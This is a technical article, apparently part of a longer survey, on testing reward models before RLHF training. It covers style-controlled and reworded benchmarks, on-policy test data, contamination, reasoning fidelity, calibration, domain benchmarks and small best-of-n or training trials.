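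RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote almost all the preferred and rejected responses, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. The exception is harmful requests, where a Llama model without safety training wrote the bad answers. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong.

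Each response comes in the three styles that Kim and colleagues later adopted, so each prompt has nine pairings of a correct and a wrong response. "Normal" accuracy covers the three pairings in which both responses have the same style, "easy" accuracy the three in which the correct response is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy the three in which the wrong response is more elaborate.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
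|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. The 46.6% that the paper's abstract calls an average performance is this model's accuracy on hard pairs, in which the worse answer has more detail or formatting. On hard mathematics pairs it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred a more elaborate wrong solution to a plainer correct one. A developer who tested it only on pairs in which the better answer was also the more elaborate one would measure an accuracy of 89%.

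The labels "easy" and "hard" are based on the assumption that reward models score elaborate answers higher. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct tends to score them lower, so it does best on the hard pairs. Even when styles match, correct and wrong answers can differ in length. In the detailed chat responses, the wrong answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so even normal accuracy slightly favours a reward model that scores shorter answers higher.

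It is less clear that RM-Bench predicts the quality of a trained policy. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 with the results of PPO, against 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the first figure strong in their abstract, but it is based on only four reward models. The p-values of 0.07 and 0.51 match a sample of 12, presumably the four models in three subject areas. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. They give reasons for this choice, but it may have made the correlation higher than it would have been with one measure throughout.

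Kim and colleagues' test in the style of RM-Bench had an r² of at most 0.41. Keeping only pairs with matching styles lowered this to 0.34. In their safety extension, scores on RM-Bench itself had a strong negative correlation with the results. Style-controlled pairs reveal a bias that ordinary pairs can hide, but a reward model that avoids that bias may still fail to detect a policy's mistakes.

### Rewording the same pairs

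Another approach is to change how a benchmark's text is written while keeping its content. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes to RewardBench's prompts and responses. Some imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and text that has gone through speech recognition. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety prompts. Nearly all the changes are designed to preserve which response is better, so a robust reward model should keep its ranking.

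In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong solution always puts its answer under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. This flaw in the benchmark means that a reward model can pick out the correct solution by its format, as well as by its length.

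All ten reward models in the study, which came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, lost accuracy under the changes, and many fell below 50% on the more adversarial ones. Their ranking changed too. Of the seven models that output a numerical score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer choosing the most accurate model would often have picked a different one if the benchmark had used different formatting or wording for the same material.

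Some of these tests use stranger inputs than a reward model would normally receive. One encodes the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet, and another adds the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the faulty one. Failing such tests doesn't show that ordinary training would go wrong. The drops in accuracy from paraphrasing are more relevant, because a policy can express the same content in many ways.

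Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. With s as the quality rating in the training data and y′ as a paraphrase of response y, its loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10. The table compares it with a reward model trained in the standard way on the same ratings.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, changed pairs |
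|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model is more accurate on the original pairs in every section, but the paraphrase-trained model led to better responses, both with best-of-64 and after fine-tuning on the responses it selected, winning up to 59% of the comparisons. A developer who relied on RewardBench would have chosen the worse reward model. However, Llama-3-70B-Instruct both judged the responses and wrote the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured the reward model that had learned from its phrasing.

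### Whether the test responses should come from the policy

During training, a reward model scores the policy's own responses, so testing it on them seems natural. Wen and colleagues tried this with their ten reward models trained with corrupted labels. They built each test set from a single language model's responses and measured how well accuracy on that set predicted the gold reward after optimising Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

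| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. The standard deviation over repeated samples was about 0.04, so their advantage over RewardBench's responses for PPO could be due to sampling noise.

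This seems to contradict the warning by Razin and colleagues that accuracy on off-policy pairs can mislead, but the reward models in the two studies differed in different ways. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs, so some were better at judging on-policy responses and others at judging off-policy ones. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in the share of flipped labels. A reward model with more flipped labels is probably worse at judging responses from every source, and if so, a test with responses from any source will show that it is worse. The source of the test responses matters when reward models are weak on different kinds of responses, as those from different developers usually are.

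Training a reward model on the policy's own responses also seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. After GRPO, the policy's win rate was 26.8% with the first reward model and 22.4% with the second. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but brought no gain on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's responses taught the reward model to favor superficial features that the judge prefers. This experiment is about training pairs, but it supports the view that reward models are best at judging the kind of responses they were trained on.

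Testing a reward model on the policy's responses doesn't remove every mismatch, because those responses change during PPO. It also matters which policy the reward model is paired with. Malik and colleagues found problems with reward models from a different lineage than the policy, whether they measured accuracy with RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE or the original RewardBench.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, how well accuracy predicted the result depended more on the quality of the test responses than on which model wrote them. They ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, divided the ranking into bins, and drew the chosen and rejected responses from different bins. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the result best when the chosen responses came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the chosen responses came from the upper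 ranks and the rejected ones from the middle. They explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell good responses from mediocre ones.

The explanation is plausible for their PPO runs, which had no KL penalty, but best-of-1,280 sampling is a strong form of selection. Middling pairs may not be the better choice for reward models that make systematic errors on top responses. Sorting responses this way also requires a gold reward or many human ratings.

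### Prompts that differ from those in training

A reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt may be a poor predictor of its performance on another. When Wen and colleagues split RewardBench by subject, accuracy on coding prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with best-of-n results on coding but only 0.24 with results on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics prompts was the best predictor of results on mathematics, at 0.61. A developer who plans to use best-of-n for a particular task has good reason to test the reward model on prompts of that kind.

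This pattern mostly did not hold with PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the PPO results on mathematics, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's responses to others. Best-of-n does not have this effect because it selects a response to each prompt separately.

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o alter a growing share of the test prompts, either by rewording them or writing new ones in the same category. Rewording had little effect on how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results, but for PPO, the Spearman correlation kept falling as the share of reworded prompts rose. A public benchmark is therefore likely to be a weaker guide when a developer's own prompts differ from it. A larger test set doesn't remove this problem. In a separate experiment, the correlation levelled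 off as Wen and colleagues added more responses.

### Public test sets and leakage

Developers test new reward models on the same few public benchmarks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, uses RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, both parts of PPE, and JudgeBench. Using the same benchmarks makes results comparable, but it also lets developers tune their reward models to the tests, even if they never train on the test pairs.

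Choosing the best-scoring of several reward models can inflate the published score. RewardBench's Chat Hard section has 456 pairs, so the measured accuracy of a reward model with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. If a developer trains 20 equally good variants and publishes the one that scores highest, its score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. This estimate assumes that the variants make independent errors, but in practice they share many, which reduces the inflation.

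Leakage, in which test material gets into the training data, can have larger effects, though the direct measurements are of language models rather than reward models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about the same amount of data. It reports that mixing in three copies of six benchmarks raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some publicly released base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those items changed the models' ranking.

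Reward models are usually built from pretrained base models and may inherit what those models have memorised. RewardBench's mathematics section is especially vulnerable to this problem because its correct solutions are the reference solutions of a dataset that has been public since 2021. A reward model could prefer them because they are familiar. No experiment described here measures how often this happens.

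*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies of test items from the training data can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data derived from the test. Reworded tests such as reWordBench make memorised text less useful, but developers can train for these too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) already uses reWordBench to compare its reward models with others.

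New prompts from real users, like most of those in RewardBench 2, cover a wider range of requests. They also avoid the leakage that affects older questions, until developers start to train on or tune to the new prompts. Verifiable answers solve the problem of wrong or disputed labels, but they restrict the test to tasks with an answer key and don't remove giveaways such as length and formatting.

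## Other ways to test a reward model before training

Pairwise accuracy only shows whether a reward model puts two scores in the right order, however well a developer chooses the test pairs. Harm-aware accuracy, reward variance, best-of-k curves and γ use more of the information in the scores. Researchers have also proposed checking a reward model's reasoning, its confidence or its fit to a specialised task. A developer can also try out the reward model on the intended policy.

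### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that compares two responses in writing and then names the better one. Accuracy measures only whether that choice is correct, so it misses poor reasoning. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such choices might learn to use bullet points rather than express sympathy.

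Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. They measured it in two public models with almost the same accuracy:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
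| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, PPE human preferences | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team then used each model to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward model compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed reference response, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The reward rose in both runs. The policy's quality on a set of benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but declined with RRM-32B.

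Their stricter measure, the fidelity score, counts an item only if both the verdict and the reason are right:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason)

On HelpSteer3 this gives 0.741 × 0.60, or 44.5%, for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%, for RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues report that, across seven reward models, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' average benchmark results, against 0.95 for the fidelity score. The team trained four of the seven models itself. It trained two of them only on whether their verdicts were right, and the other two with the paper's own method, R-Align, which also required the right reason. The table, calculated from the paper's published figures, shows how the correlations change when some of the models are left out.

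| Benchmark and measure | All seven | Without RRM-32B | Without RRM-32B and the two R-Align models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| HelpSteer3, fidelity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| RewardBench 2, accuracy | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| RewardBench 2, fidelity | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| PPE, accuracy | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| PPE, fidelity | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

One model, RRM-32B, accounts for most of accuracy's poor showing. The fidelity score's remaining advantage comes from the R-Align models, which were trained to score well on it. The last column gives no sign that the fidelity score predicts anything accuracy doesn't among reward models trained in the usual way, though four models are too few to show that accuracy is better. In one comparison, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained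 with this version averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original.

The way the team judged the reasons also limits the result. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each reward model's reason matched. For HelpSteer3, it combined human annotators' comments into the references. For the other two benchmarks, it had only the preference label to work from and wrote its own justification, so a reward model with a different but valid reason could fail. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks, but its reasons were compared with references it had written. In a human check of 53 rationales, all from Qwen3-14B, Gemini-3-Pro's judgements agreed well with the human ones, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1.

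The idea remains plausible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also reports inconsistencies between generative reward models' verdicts and their reasoning. Policies trained with R-Align reward models scored about 2 points higher on average than those trained with the verdict-only versions, at both model sizes. But the policy receives only the verdict, so bad reasoning matters only if it leads to wrong verdicts on new responses. A developer could check for wrong verdicts directly on the policy's own responses. This check also works for ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

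### When confidence matters

Because the Bradley–Terry formula turns a score difference into a probability, every verdict comes with a confidence. A well-calibrated reward model is right on 80% of the pairs to which it assigns 80%, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the pairs into bins by confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) · | share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

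Suppose a reward model assigns 90% confidence to 600 pairs and gets 80% of them right. It assigns 60% confidence to another 400 pairs and gets 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 72%, and its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

A reward model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it gives nearly equal scores to all responses, its confidence is about 50% on every pair, and if it is right half the time, its calibration is almost perfect. Conversely, doubling every score raises a confidence of 73% to 88% without changing which response in a pair scores higher.

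This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found almost no relation between calibration error and the results of optimisation. Under best-of-n, which ignores the distances between scores, the policy from the best-calibrated reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.36, little better than a random choice. In policy-gradient training, if all the scores are too far apart by the same factor, the developer can adjust the KL penalty to compensate. An uneven error could do more harm. If a reward model is overconfident on coding prompts and underconfident on conversation, coding will have too much influence on the updates, and no single multiplier can correct this.

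Calibration and accuracy often improve together. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidates. They converted the scores into the probability that candidate i is best,

exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

with the sum running over all four. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the leading candidate 61%. Better-calibrated reward models tended to have higher benchmark scores, but the relationship was imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is less gradual on those tasks, since one small error can make the whole answer wrong. They leave the effect of calibration on trained policies to future work. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), three 32-billion-parameter models had accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9% on RewardBench,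 with calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%. When the two measures move together like this, calibration adds little to a comparison.

It is useful when a developer acts on the confidence itself. Suppose a developer labels pairs for DPO and keeps only those with an average confidence of 95%. If the reward model is well calibrated, about 5% of the labels will be wrong. Without calibration, the developer can still discard the least certain half of the pairs but can't tell how many errors remain. *WildReward* (2026) shows how cheap the correction can be. It converts a score difference into a confidence with

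σ( a · difference + b )

and fits a and b on half of RM-Bench's pairs with matching styles. On the other half, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 3%.

Deciding whether a single response is safe enough to show a user requires labels for individual responses, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Calibrating score differences isn't enough, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score isn't a probability, and that safety filters, or systems that choose which model should answer a request, need an extra calibration step.

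### Benchmarks for a particular use

A general benchmark may leave out what matters most in a specialised application. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points the user cares about. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to cover these points and another to avoid them. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's needs, giving 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 to those written to cover the points and 1.4 to 1.5 to those written to avoid them.

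Most of the reward models in the study received no information about the user, so they could only succeed where a user's wishes overlapped with general quality. The chosen responses were also somewhat better in general. On questions about society and culture, they averaged 4.97 for helpfulness, against 4.30 for the rejected responses. The best accuracy in any subject area was 75.9%, while a model given the user's list reached 98 to 99%.

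To test whether the benchmark predicts results, Ma and colleagues tried six reward models on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. They used best-of-16 and PPO without a KL penalty, and a larger Qwen model scored how well the responses met the users' needs. The starting policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
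| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

The benchmark's Spearman correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. Two earlier personalised test sets did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The benchmark's low correlations are mostly due to InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, the least accurate model, which came second in both trials. Without it, they would be 0.7 and 0.9. The paper's confidence intervals for each model's accuracy are narrow, but more test questions can't make up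 for having so few reward models.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It has 13,893 prompts from 118 cases, each with six sessions, and every prompt includes a summary of the earlier conversation. The chosen response is the counsellor's original reply. The rejected responses were written by language models told to make subtle versions of mistakes that clients have reported, such as judging the client. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

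About half of the prompts set the counsellor's reply against one rejected response, and the rest set it against four. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 chose the counsellor's reply in 86.5% of the pairs but 67.0% of the longer lists. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a generative judge, chose it in 78.0% of the pairs and 73.4% of the lists. A developer choosing between the two would therefore pick Llama based on the pairs and DeepSeek based on the lists.

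Rankings on PRMB had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The paper's p-values match a sample of nine reward models, which is too small to establish that difference. The best-of-16 test also resembles the benchmark too closely. Zhou and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, to compare each selected response with a reference counsellor's reply, and the benchmark labels the counsellor's reply as correct. A reward model that only recognised how counsellors write could do well on both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is appropriate as therapy.

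### Trying the reward model on the intended policy

In Ma and colleagues' table, the best-of-16 results predict the PPO results far better than accuracy does. The best-of-16 and PPO rankings of the six reward models differ only in the order of two neighbours, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. However, six reward models is a small sample, and both trials used the same policy and judge, which makes agreement more likely. The best-of-16 results also did not predict the worst PPO outcomes. All six reward models improved the responses under best-of-16, but PPO training with two of them left the policy worse than it started.

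Best-of-n takes the least compute of the direct tests because it involves no training. For 500 prompts with 16 responses each, the policy generates 8,000 responses, which the developer can reuse for every candidate reward model. People or a trusted judge then compare the selected responses without knowing which reward model selected them. They can skip prompts where two reward models select the same response. If one model's selections are better 60% of the time, the developer needs about 190 of the remaining prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they are better 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780.

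*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends this kind of test after finding that higher accuracy on preference pairs does not necessarily mean better best-of-n selection. After retraining on checked outputs from the policy, the paper's reward model chose better image captions but scored lower on the benchmark.

The same samples can also help forecast what training will change. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes how to compare a current reward model with a possible replacement. The developer samples about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scores them with both models, and standardises the scores as the training run will. For any measurable behaviour f, such as length, the developer then calculates the covariance between f and the change in score, Δr, within each prompt and averages the results across prompts.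 If the new model raises the scores of longer responses more, the covariance is positive and the method forecasts longer responses. To forecast quality, the developer can use a stronger judge's quality ratings as f.

This works because, for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, a small change Δr in the scores changes the average of f by about

Cov(f, Δr) / β

The approximation holds only for small changes, so the recipe includes tracking the KL divergence during training and repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint with the current policy's responses. In this recipe, the developer uses the covariance mainly to predict the direction of change. To predict the size of the change, the developer has to calibrate the covariance on an earlier change to the same training setup.

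Short training runs are more realistic but take much more computation. A run of 200 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt, needs 102,400 responses, plus the computation for the updates. Three runs for each of two reward models need more than 600,000 responses. Differences between runs can also come from the random seed, the learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when training is unstable, the last policy can be much worse than the best one reached. A developer can reduce this problem by evaluating several checkpoints from every run and deciding in advance how to select one.

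A separate judge has to rate the policies, because the training reward can't reliably show which is better. In the RRM-32B run, the reward rose steadily while quality fell. Two reward models may also use different scales. Even when answers were checked automatically, *CircuitLens* (2026) found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later test accuracy. Its runs used different selections of training problems, however, so a low reward may partly reflect harder problems.

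A short run also tends to favour reward models with widely spread scores, because they train the policy faster, and the run may end before overoptimisation begins. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, as well as after the same number of updates, helps distinguish reward models that score responses well from those that only train the policy faster.

### A choice between two reward models

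Suppose a developer is choosing between reward models V and W for policy-gradient training. V has 84% accuracy on a public benchmark and W has 79%. However, W's scores on the intended policy's responses have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each prompt, compared with 0.3 for V, after the same standardisation. The developer can run the following checks, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

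| Check | Work required | Result that favours V | Result that favours W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare published results by subject, and the models' lineages | Almost none | V leads on prompts like the developer's own | V leads only on unrelated prompts, or only W shares the policy's lineage |
| Score 16 responses to each of 300 prompts | 4,800 responses | V's scores are narrower by a similar factor on every prompt | V is almost flat on many prompts where W isn't |
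| Have a trusted judge rate four responses per prompt | 1,200 ratings | V's scores correlate better with quality | W's scores correlate better with quality |
| Compare the best-of-16 picks | Up to 300 comparisons | V's picks are better | W's picks are better |
| Train three short runs with each model | Over 600,000 responses, plus updates | V's policies are better at the same KL divergence | W's policies are better at the same KL divergence and stay better |

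If V's scores are more narrowly spread than W's by about the same factor on every prompt, the developer can compensate by multiplying V's scores or lowering the KL penalty. Neither change restores the missing signal if V's scores are flat only on some prompts. W's wider spread could also come from a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, and the developer can check for this on the same 4,800 responses.

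The quality ratings show whether the spread is useful. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and their correlation with the scores is 0.5 for V and 0.3 for W. If everything is normally distributed, this corresponds to accuracies of about 67% and 60% on the policy's own responses. For a small amount of optimisation,

gain in true reward ≈ correlation · sd(g) · sd(r) / β

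KL divergence ≈ sd(r)² / (2β²)

where sd is the standard deviation within a prompt. With β = 1 for both, V gains 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and W gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. W looks better, but its policy has moved four times as far, with a KL divergence of 0.18 against 0.045. Halving β for V brings it to the same divergence as W and raises its gain to 0.30. In this case the developer should choose V and adjust the penalty. If the correlations were the other way round, W would be better at any given divergence, despite its lower benchmark score.

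A developer using best-of-n can ignore the spread and stop after comparing the picks. With 300 prompts, that comparison can detect a 60–40 advantage if the models disagree on about two thirds of the prompts, but it will probably miss a 55–45 one. If the result is close and the developer plans to use policy gradient, the short training runs are worth doing. If V's policies hardly change in those runs, the developer should adjust the penalty or the scale of the scores and repeat the runs before rejecting V. If W's policies lead early but fall behind V's at a larger KL divergence, W is the better choice for a run that will be stopped early, and V for a longer one.
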